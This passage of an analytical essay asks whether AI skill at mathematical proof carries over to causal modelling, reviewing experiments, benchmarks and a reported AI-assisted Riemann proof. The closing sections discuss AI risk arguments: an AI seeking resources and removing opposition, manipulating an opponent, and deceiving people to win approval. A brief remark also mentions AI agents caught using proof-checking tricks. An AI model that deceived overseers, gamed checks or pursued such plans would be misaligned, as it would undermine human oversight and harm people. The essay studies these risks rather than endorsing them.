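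In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) got much better results by training a 14-billion-parameter model directly on seven kinds of causal calculation. Reinforcement learning on only 3,500 questions raised its accuracy from 27.2 to 93.5 per cent. The model had already learned to reason at length, largely about mathematics and code, but it scored only 1.4 per cent at calculating the probability that a cause was necessary for its effect. A short first stage of imitation training raised that score to 78.8 per cent. This sudden improvement suggests the model had mostly lacked the right formula or answer format.

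In both experiments, models learned to calculate with a causal model and sometimes applied the skill to new kinds of question. These calculations are mathematical, so training in mathematics could plausibly improve them. Neither experiment tested whether a model could find out which causal model was true.

### The missing experiment

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that trains a system on mathematics and then tests its ability to discover causes. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) presents a proof that imitation and two related methods have limited ability to distinguish causal models that produce similar observations, which is a reason to doubt that imitation would be enough for causal discovery. The paper proposes asking the language model simple questions, such as whether one variable changes when someone sets another,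 and combining the answers with a separate Bayesian program. But these answers still come from the language model, so they cannot replace a real experiment on something the model has no information about.

A direct test would start with four copies of one model. All four would first learn the answer format of the final test, so that better formatting would not be mistaken for better reasoning. The first would then get reinforcement learning on formal proofs, with rewards based on the output of a checker such as Lean. The second would get the same amount of training on difficult puzzles that involve neither theorems nor causes but need equally long answers. The third would practise discovering causes, and the fourth would get none of this additional training.

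The final test would put each copy in invented worlds that it could not have read about. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) describes a similar task in which people and language models discover how a system works by acting on it. People needed 7.4 attempts on average to find their first solution and 3.7 to find the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models, needed 7.2 and then 2.6. The worlds for the new test should also contain hidden factors and chance, and allow only a few interventions. Each copy would then predict the effects of actions it had not tried. A separate test would give it the full causal model, to show whether it had become better at finding causal models or only at calculating with them.

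The comparison between proofs and puzzles matters most. If the untrained copy finds the right causal model in 40 per cent of worlds, the puzzle copy in 50 and the proof copy in 51, then proof training has helped, but no more than other practice at long reasoning would. If the proof copy reached 65 per cent, something more specific to proof would have to be carrying over. To reliably detect a difference of five percentage points near the middle of the scale, researchers would need about 1,600 worlds for each copy. They should also repeat the training several times, since two runs of the same procedure can produce rather different models.

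Researchers could also test the copy trained to discover causes on proofs, to see whether transfer works in the other direction. Pretraining would still be a problem, because all the copies would already have been trained on mathematics and science, and the further training might only bring out what they had learned then. Researchers could avoid this by training small models from scratch on text without either subject, but such models might be too weak to learn proof or causal discovery at all.

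## What came with mathematical ability in AI

Nobody has isolated the effect of proof training, but AI developers have built systems that answer mathematical questions people had failed to answer for decades. How they built these systems is some evidence, though messy, of what proof requires.

In early 2021, theorem proving was one of the things people said AI couldn't do. Nate Soares replied that "good" theorem proving was "a hair's breadth away from full AGI already", as Bensinger quotes in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the range of a human mind, including causal modelling. Soares's forecast therefore implies that a machine that became good at proof would very nearly be good at finding causes too.

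The word "good" makes the forecast hard to score. Soares said that bad theorem proving doesn't count. If only an AGI's proofs count as good, the forecast is true by definition. A fairer standard is that a good prover settles questions that experts have worked on for years without success. "A hair's breadth" is also vague. Soares gave no date for AGI, so the phrase makes more sense as a measure of how much engineers would have to change a good prover to get an AGI.

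On this reading, Soares would be wrong if engineers built a good prover that knew nothing about the physical world. His view would also look doubtful if good provers stayed far behind people at most other intellectual work despite years of effort by their developers. It would look right if good provers needed only small changes, or none, to plan experiments and run projects.

### Proof as a one-player game

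AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, treats proving a theorem in Lean as a game. A position is the list of statements still to prove, and a move is a Lean command, such as splitting a claim into cases or applying a known lemma. Lean rejects illegal moves and updates the list after legal ones, and the player wins when the list is empty. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how far each position is from a finished proof, while a search program explores the most promising sequences of moves. When the search finds a proof, training makes the network more likely to suggest the moves in it. DeepMind had used essentially the same method for Go and chess.

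AlphaProof needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean, so DeepMind used another language model to translate ordinary mathematics problems into millions of formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but this hardly mattered because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement. For the hardest problems, it also practised on variations before returning to the originals.

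AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People helped by translating the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

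Bensinger points out that AlphaGo's hypotheses are limited to sequences of Go positions, and that reasoning about the physical universe poses different kinds of problems. AlphaProof is similarly limited to Lean. Its network began as a language model trained on code and mathematical text, but it could output only Lean commands, so nobody could use it to find out why a pump had stopped. Olympiad-level proof therefore does not require a model of the physical world. But people had already solved every olympiad problem, so AlphaProof's medal doesn't meet the standard for a good prover.

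Specialised provers kept improving. Aristotle, built by the AI company Harmonic, writes its proofs in Lean and reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad problems. By January 2026, however, Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* grouped Aristotle with tools for formalization, which turn ordinary proofs into formal ones, and linked a surge in solved problems to GPT-5.2, a general model from OpenAI. That spring, mathematicians tested four AI systems on research problems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university teams' programs that call publicly available models.

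### General models overtake the specialists

A general model learns from text on many subjects, including mathematics, and is then trained further on many kinds of task. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model of this type solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, kept to the contestants' time limits and used no tools. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning rather than a method designed for the task.

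AI could clearly prove theorems well by May 2026, when another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI said it had not trained this model specifically for mathematics or designed it to search through proof strategies. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites the result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

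In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten open problems, in subjects from group theory to lattice cryptography. An internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, found the solutions using computing that would cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's list prices. The same model then translated each argument into Lean, work previously done by specialised provers.

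In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). If each group stands for one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. Few mathematicians make progress on 372 open problems in a lifetime. Most of the results came from a single prompt, so nobody was steering the model towards those answers (Quanta Magazine, summarised in Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

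Surprisingly, general models came out ahead of narrow provers. In chess, special-purpose programs beat the world's best players long before any general model could play a decent game. If proof were like chess, narrow provers should have got to the famous problems first. Broad training apparently helps with proof, and this is probably the best evidence for Soares's view in the record.

The success of general models at mathematics is still weak evidence of a link with causal modelling in particular. Broad training includes the mathematical literature, a lot of code and practice at long arguments in prose, and any of these could explain the result. Companies have also spent far more on general models than on specialised provers, because most customers pay for general models, so a specialised prover with the same budget might have done as well.

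### The Riemann hypothesis and the human contribution

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who thinks the next result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, removed the suspicion that AI was only solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. For decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the problem whose solution would be a warning sign, and a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

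On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and volunteers around the world checked it within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies that it is correct. The checks also ruled out both tricks that Tan and Syrgkanis caught their AI agents using. The proof relies on no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem is exactly the one in Lean's public library, not a weaker version.

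Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea. An older method had proved a similar statement about certain curves by using polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this, and Claude proposed a way to imitate it with objects from another part of number theory. The central idea of the most famous AI proof therefore came from reasoning by analogy, one of the more promising candidates for a shared core. But both sides of the analogy were mathematical, so it is no evidence that Claude would notice that a blocked pipe behaves like a faulty circuit.

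Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide, reduces the theorem to 13 statements that it doesn't prove. A human mathematician who proves a theorem can nearly always explain why it is true, but with a formal checker, people can now have a proof years before they have an explanation.

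In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of large claims about AI, argues that the proof does not mean AGI has arrived. He says that Alpöge guided the work for months and that an AGI would not have needed him. (The timeline in Alpöge's own note runs from 6 October to 16 November.) Marcus may be right about AGI, but this argument does not show it, because mathematicians often need guidance from colleagues and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

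The human contribution matters more if it is always the same one. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post (2026) in June that the models were weak at understanding why people were working on a problem, and that they "don't have broader agendas". Someone still had to decide that the 4,000 problems were worth posing. Such decisions are partly causal, because they require predicting what the research would lead to, but they also require a sense of what matters.

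### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel would not be surprised by a model that solves famous problems without seeing why they matter. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and no privileged way to list or weight them. One set of weights might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another equally reasonable set might give a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that general intelligence varies by degree along a huge number of dimensions, which nobody can reduce to a single scale without making arbitrary choices.

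Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI systems' different architecture and history give them combinations of strengths and weaknesses that we aren't used to. In February 2026 they wrote that AI systems struggled to interpret everyday scenes reliably and to do things that take manual dexterity. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can also make an image-recognition program mistake one object for another. Critics have taken this to show that such programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people are stupid.

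An odd failure therefore doesn't show that a system lacks broad ability, and a good prover that made a few strange mistakes elsewhere would not refute Soares. One brilliant performance isn't enough to show that a system has broad ability, either. People who do well on IQ tests are usually good at other things too, but we can't assume that the same holds for machines, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not direct evidence of how well Claude would investigate an outbreak of disease.

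Their argument about scales is less damaging to the idea of a shared core than it may seem. A system that beats another at every task ranks higher under any choice of weights. The weights matter only when rankings differ across tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single scale loses a lot of information only to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. For people, they rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly, which is hard to reconcile with the positive manifold. Language models have an even stronger general factor than people, at least on the benchmarks used so far.

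An uneven profile is also compatible with a core. Suppose that a model's score in each domain depends on a core that serves all of them and on how much useful practice it has had in that one:

score = core × practice

A model with a core of 5 that has had 8 units of practice at proof and 2 at causal modelling scores 40 on proof and 10 on causal modelling. If its developers double the core and change nothing else, it scores 80 and 20. The gap grows from 30 points to 60, although the whole improvement came from the shared core. Practice is very unequal in reality too, since developers can produce mathematics problems by the million and check the answers in moments, while a single medical trial may take years.

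This reply is weak because it can explain almost any set of scores. If the second model had scored 80 and 10, a defender of the core could say that it must have had only half as much causal practice. The reply is testable only if someone measures practice separately. If practice is unchanged, a better core should raise both scores in the same proportion. If one score doubled and the other did not change, this simple version of the theory would be wrong.

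### Trained on both

Even a general model that excelled at both proof and causal modelling would not show that the two share a core, because developers train such models on both. Later stages of training may reward correct proofs as well as working software repairs. A model called "general-purpose" because of its intended uses may still have had a lot of practice at mathematics.

The evidence for a common core would be much stronger if a model trained only on mathematics became good at causal modelling. AlphaProof's training was close to this, but its output was restricted to Lean, so it could not have shown any such ability. The general models can answer causal questions, but they were trained on much more than mathematics. Together, these systems show that a machine can reach olympiad level at proof without any causal modelling of the physical world, and that one machine can learn a great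 deal of mathematics along with much else.

Yudkowsky's reaction to the Riemann proof suggests a different kind of common core. He expects the methods behind it to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. His claim is about how developers train models, not about what a model trained on proofs can do. If he is right, progress in causal modelling should be fastest where tests are quick and cheap, as with a bug in a program, and slowest where each answer takes a trial with hundreds of patients.

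## How well AI systems model causes

Causal modelling is harder to score than a proof, which a computer can score in seconds. The tests researchers have built for language models also require four quite different things.

| What the test demands | A question of this kind | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a known causal fact | Does a town's altitude affect its temperature, or the reverse? | Altitude affects temperature |
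| Calculating in a given model | Harvests are good on 70 per cent of irrigated farms and 40 per cent of others, and nothing else influences both irrigation and harvests. Would more irrigation mean more good harvests? | Yes |
| Inferring causes from statistics | A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and there are no hidden causes. Does A cause C? | Yes |
| Discovering causes by acting | Put any of these four objects on the machine, as often as you like. Which ones switch it on? | Depends on the machine |

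An AI system can answer the altitude question from memory. The farm question supplies the whole causal model, so it requires only arithmetic. The question about A, B and C takes a short deduction. If C caused both A and B, or were the middle link of a chain between them, A and B would normally correlate. They don't, so both must be causes of C. Only the machine question requires a system to decide what to find out.

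### Causal parrots

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that methods built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correctly identified the cause in 97 per cent of a standard set of pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature. The models were given only the variables' names. The methods were 13 percentage points more accurate than earlier algorithms, which used measurements.

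Others thought the models were only recalling causal knowledge. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, judged that the models could answer from existing knowledge, like a panel of experts, but could not yet discover anything new. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, went further and argued that language models "cannot be causal". Text is full of statements such as "smoking causes cancer", so a system that learns only which words go together will still connect smoking and cancer in the right direction. They conjectured that language models answer causal questions correctly when their training text contains such facts, and found that the models of the time were at best weak at repeating them.

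This argument is about where a model's knowledge comes from. Most people learned from others that smoking causes cancer, and they can still use that fact to decide whether to smoke. But a model that only repeats what it has read could not answer questions about causes that nobody has written about, and two tests from 2023 were meant to include such questions.

CLadder consists of yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains that a program calculates each answer from a causal model and uses a template to put the question into words. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), which includes the original CLadder study, calls the task "highly challenging" for language models. The other test, Corr2Cause, comes from *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) and has more than 200,000 questions like the one about A, B and C.

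Several models did poorly on Corr2Cause. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024), Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues improved the results of five models by leading them through a standard causal discovery algorithm one step at a time. This suggests the models had done poorly partly because they lacked a procedure, which any system good at following formal rules should be able to learn. No one seems to have published scores on this test for the leading models of 2026.

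### High scores on CLadder

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) report newer CLadder scores in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, based on 9,866 questions of ten types that they generated afresh. They tested language models and a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees. They trained the random forest on superficial features of the questions, such as their length, which of two numbers was larger and whether the word "increase" appeared. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would get about 50. "Reasoning" means the model worked through the problem before answering.

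| | All questions | Collider questions | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 84.4 | 73.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 93.5 | 69.7 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 94.7 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| Random forest | 86.8 | 100.0 | 48.6 |

The random forest does not model causes, yet it beat every language model that answered without reasoning, except those that Clarke and colleagues had trained on CLadder questions. Many of the questions contain patterns that give the answer away. In questions like the one about farms, comparing the first two probabilities and checking for the word "increase" or "decrease" is nearly always enough. Collider questions are about two unrelated things that both influence a third, and the right answer depends only on whether the question is phrased positively (one affects the other) or negatively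 (one does not affect the other).

Clarke and colleagues then deleted the background and the description of the causal model from each question. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Deleting probabilities instead made the answers impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data. They raise a similar doubt about the large gains that Chen, Chen and Lu got by training a model on causal calculations.

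These experiments show that a model can do well on CLadder without causal reasoning, but they don't show that the models do none. If a question doesn't mention hidden factors, taking its numbers at face value is a sensible guess. The patterns also don't explain some of the scores in the table. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got only 69.7 per cent of the collider questions right, although their wording reveals the answers. GPT-5.5 got 94 per cent of the deterministic counterfactuals right, while the random forest did no better than guessing on them.

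Results on CounterBench, another test of counterfactual questions but with abstract variable names, are harder to interpret. Every OpenAI model that Clarke and colleagues tried, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning, scored about 50 per cent, while the random forest scored 79.1 per cent. The models might have failed because they had only learned CLadder's patterns, or because they read CounterBench's questions differently than intended. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The study did not include GPT-6 or Claude Fable.

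### Orbits without forces

Language models learn mostly by predicting text, so it matters whether prediction alone can produce a causal model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this on the motion of planets, where physicists already know the right model. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It became extremely accurate, with an average squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than if it had predicted that the planet would stay where it was.

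According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues showed the network some true forces, trained it to predict others and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

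This comparison is a little unfair, because a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so nobody could work out that mass from the path. But the network also predicted forces badly when Vafa and colleagues rescaled them so that the masses no longer mattered. It did no better with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses can be worked out from their movements.

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would go by fitting an ellipse to its path, decades before Newton explained the force behind it. But the ellipse can't be used to work out what would happen if the sun lost half its mass. The network was never trained on a change of that sort, and Richens and Everitt's theorem gives a reason to expect a causal model only in agents that cope with such changes.

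In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a transformer to represent forces by making three changes to Vafa and colleagues' method. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which the network at first treated as unrelated symbols. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. With these two changes, the network learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole curve and developed representations of Newton's forces.

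So prediction can lead to something like a causal model, but the network's design matters a great deal. The restriction helped because, in Newton's mechanics, two successive positions a short time apart are enough to determine the next one. Liu and colleagues knew this in advance, but a scientist studying an unknown system would not know which restriction to impose.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading language models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and 10 values of the force, without identifying the values as forces. Most of their predictions were poor. The models had surely read about Newton's law many times, but they didn't recognise that it applied. Newer models may do better.

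### What switches on the machine?

Psychologists have long studied causal discovery with a "blicket detector", a machine that switches on when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Under an OR rule, any one blicket is enough to switch it on, and under an AND rule, all the blickets must be on it. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave a four-object version to 102 adults and six language models. Each adult and model could test any combination of objects before naming the blickets and the rule.

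There are 16 possible sets of blickets and two rules, which makes 32 hypotheses. Suppose that A and B are the blickets. Under an OR rule, testing each object alone identifies the blickets and the rule in four tests, because A and B switch the machine on and the others don't. Under an AND rule, none of the four tests switches the machine on, which leaves 11 possible sets of two or more blickets, so the next step is to try combinations. The table shows how often people and some of the models got both the objects and the rule right.

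| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally did worse than the best people under the AND rule, but they selected those people for having got everything right. GPT-5 did better than the average adult. When it succeeded under the AND rule, it used about as many tests as successful adults did (10.4 on average, against 11.2). The size of its lead is uncertain because its 24 trials were six arrangements of blickets, each repeated four times.

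Running their own tests helped adults identify the right objects. Under the AND rule, 69 per cent of those who did so succeeded, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched a recording of someone else's tests. Young children may find the two rules equally easy. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) cites earlier evidence for this and reports that children exploring an online detector performed about 12.4 actions on average under either rule.

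By April 2026 the basic task had become too easy for AI. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), every agent solved the simple AND and OR versions in every run. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses a harder version with 45 turns. The model alternates between stating its current guess and running a test, so researchers can count how often it looks for evidence against its guess.

Even so, a blicket detector leaves out much of what makes causes hard to find. The machine never misfires, and all the possible causes are visible on the table, whereas caution went unrecorded in the pill example.

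### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation built. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has at most seven actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a square. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people had one attempt at each game and the same information as the AI systems.

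The score for a level depends on how many actions a typical successful person needed (h) and how many the system took (a):

score = (h / a)²

If people need 10 actions and a system takes 100, it scores 1 per cent. The score for very fast solutions is capped, and later levels count for more. A system that matched people on the first of five levels in every game, and got no further, would score 6.7 per cent overall. In March 2026 the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent.

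On the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent on this setup by September, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. In November, according to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. With a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent.

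The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is too harsh. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and this one improved Astra's memory of its own reasoning without giving it any information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction. He thinks harnesses made for the benchmark should not be allowed, but general settings available to every customer are fair.

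ARC Prize says the test requires AI to build "causal world models", and thinks Astra has passed it. Much of the task is causal discovery. The player learns by intervention, pressing a key, seeing what moves and working out a rule. When Astra could also run its own code, it wrote programs that modelled each game and checked their predictions against what happened. This combines causal discovery with formal calculation, because once Astra had the rules, it could search for a winning sequence of moves much as a prover searches for a proof.

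But the games avoid the problem that made the pill example hard. They are deterministic, and nothing changes until the player acts. If a door opens right after a click, the player can be fairly sure that the click opened it, because no hidden trait of the player causes both the click and the opening. Some games also let the player undo a move, which is rarely possible in medicine.

The score also mixes causal modelling with memory, planning and guessing the goal. GPT-6 Astra's rise from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent shows how much memory can matter, so a low score is weak evidence that a system can't find causes. The score counts actions but not thinking. On its most thorough run with preserved reasoning, Astra cost about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried. ARC Prize initially reported that Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96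 per cent of levels, but Constantin notes that ARC Prize later revised five of its metrics.

### Rising in the same months as mathematics

Between March and November 2026, the best ARC-AGI-3 score on the standard setup rose from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent. In the same months, AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture and helped find the Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A shared core could produce this pattern, but so could almost anything else that improved during that time, such as memory for long tasks or the amount of reinforcement learning.

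Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier tests, intentionally or not. Those tests represent each colour with a number, and Gemini 3 once used the right numbers in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code.

By January 2026 people were using GPT-5.2 to solve open mathematical problems. Yet in March a later model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.2 per cent on games that ordinary people can usually finish in minutes. Mathematical skill, at least up to that level, had not brought with it the skills these games require.

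The missing skills may not all have been causal. Researchers designed a setup for three of the games and then tried it on others. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. The model could evidently see the grid and press the keys well enough, and on some games it lacked only a good strategy.

Comparing models released close together removes some of the effect of general progress. ARC Prize's leaderboard also covers ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which a model infers a rule from a few examples without acting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 per cent on it in September, and Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent in November. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4 per cent and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6 per cent. Differences in setup may account for part of this gap, but being good at inferring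 rules from given examples doesn't guarantee being good at finding them by acting. Comparing proof scores with ARC-AGI-3 scores in the same way would give more direct evidence about a shared core.

A narrow system may also be able to make this kind of discovery. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, using an open-source system that can run offline. If that system turns out to be poor at mathematics, it will be a counterpart to AlphaProof, which could only prove theorems.

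## What a shared core would mean for AI risk

AlphaProof can only prove theorems, and Tufa Labs' system, which works out the rules of games, may be just as narrow. If developers can keep abilities separate in this way, they could build useful systems that don't understand people well enough to manipulate them. A shared core would make that difficult, because an AI built for mathematics or science would already be close to being able to model and influence people. Some researchers also argue that abilities have such a core but values do not, in which case an AI could keep its abilities in new situations but stop behaving well.

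### Keeping abilities apart

AlphaGo considers only moves on a Go board. As *general intelligence* points out, AlphaGo could not have phoned its opponent, Lee Sedol, in the middle of the night to make him play badly the next day. A more general AI with the goal of winning that game might learn that it has an opponent, that tired people play worse and that a ringing phone wakes them up.

People affect almost everything that happens around them, so an AI that is good at finding out what influences real outcomes will soon have to model people. An AI that is good at proofs would come to model people only if skill at proof also brought skill at causal modelling.

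AlphaProof shows that an AI can be limited to proofs, but the strongest provers of 2026 are general models trained on a great deal of text about people. A company could allow such a model to output only Lean proofs. The model would still retain what it learned about people, and the restriction would no longer hold if someone connected the model to an email account.

Limiting an AI to one science is harder to define. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does one scientific task without modeling people. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger has in mind all the work that scientists do in a field. That work includes finding money, training students and running trials in which patients lie about taking their pills. An AI that did all of it would have to model people whether or not proof and causal reasoning share a core.

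Bensinger also thinks the danger comes from ambitious plans, whatever their subject. He considers a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some extremely hard technical goal, such as simulating a whole human brain on a computer. He expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because plans that work tend to include gathering resources and removing possible opposition. AI systems don't pick plans at random, and those that learn from human writing presumably start with fairly human plans. Bensinger replies that a system can imitate people very well without being like a person inside. He adds that nobody knows how to verify that an AI designing tiny machines is thinking only about a particular room, so nobody could check that an AI meant for one science was thinking only about that science.

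*AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect disaster from AI. In it, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, gives two answers to people who suggest using AI only for some safe task. The first is that the task sometimes requires powerful thinking that isn't safe. The second, which he says applies more often, is that doing the task won't stop another company from building a dangerous AI six months later. Only the first answer depends on how closely abilities are connected, because the second is about competition.

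### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) describes a different way to get general capability, using a large collection of AI services that each have a limited task but together could do anything a general AI could. One service would develop new ones. AI research consists of tasks that people do, so AI could automate it piece by piece, and progress could speed up without any system rewriting itself.

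Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system receives a text, returns a translation and is finished. Broad knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would improve its translations, but developers who optimised it for quality and speed would get a system that used this knowledge only to translate. For medical research, Drexler would divide the work among many systems under human supervision, so nobody would have to define human welfare for any of them.

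A shared core would not refute this proposal, because the proposal doesn't require the systems to be ignorant. The translator could understand people extremely well and still be safe, because manipulating them is not part of its task. But its safety would then depend entirely on what developers had trained it to do. Someone who stole it could retrain it to manipulate people, and the more its existing abilities overlapped with those needed for manipulation, the less retraining it would need. Drexler accepts that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, strengthen criminals and produce addictive products.

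He also argued that all-purpose agents would offer no compelling advantage over services, but the market has developed differently. Although companies do sell AI as a service, the same few general models do the translating, programming and mathematics.

### Twelve values and a thirteenth

If an AI's good values carried over to new situations as reliably as its abilities, it would matter less that its abilities were hard to separate. Yudkowsky's example of the 1,000 issues on Arbital is meant to show why they might not. A simple formula makes the problem clearer. Suppose that how good an outcome is depends on 13 features, such as how much health, knowledge or friendship it contains, and that each feature has a weight:

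value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃

An AI has to learn the weights from people's judgements. Twelve sufficiently different judgements would be enough to learn the first 12 weights. But if none of the first 1,000 issues involves the thirteenth feature, x₁₃ is always zero, and any value of w₁₃ fits all 1,000 judgements.

The thirteenth feature might be whether people keep their memories. An AI that allocates hospital beds and schedules road repairs would never have to consider this. Then someone asks it to reduce grief, and it thinks of a plan to erase people's memories of the dead. The plan scores 10 on the other features, and people would give the loss of memories a weight of −50, so its true value is −40. A preference for simplicity makes matters worse, because the simplest rule that fits the 1,000 judgements leaves memories out, and the AI would confidently give the plan a value of 10.

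The two pill models show that questions of fact can have the same problem, since nobody can tell from records alone, however many there are, whether the pill works. But a factual mistake can come to light when someone acts on it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that "reality hits back" at false beliefs. For example, a health service that gives everyone a useless pill will see as many colds as before. An AI with the wrong value of w₁₃ gets no such correction, because its plan to erase memories works as it predicted. Only people can object, but their judgements contain predictable errors, and an AI that learns to seek their approval could get more of it by deceiving them.

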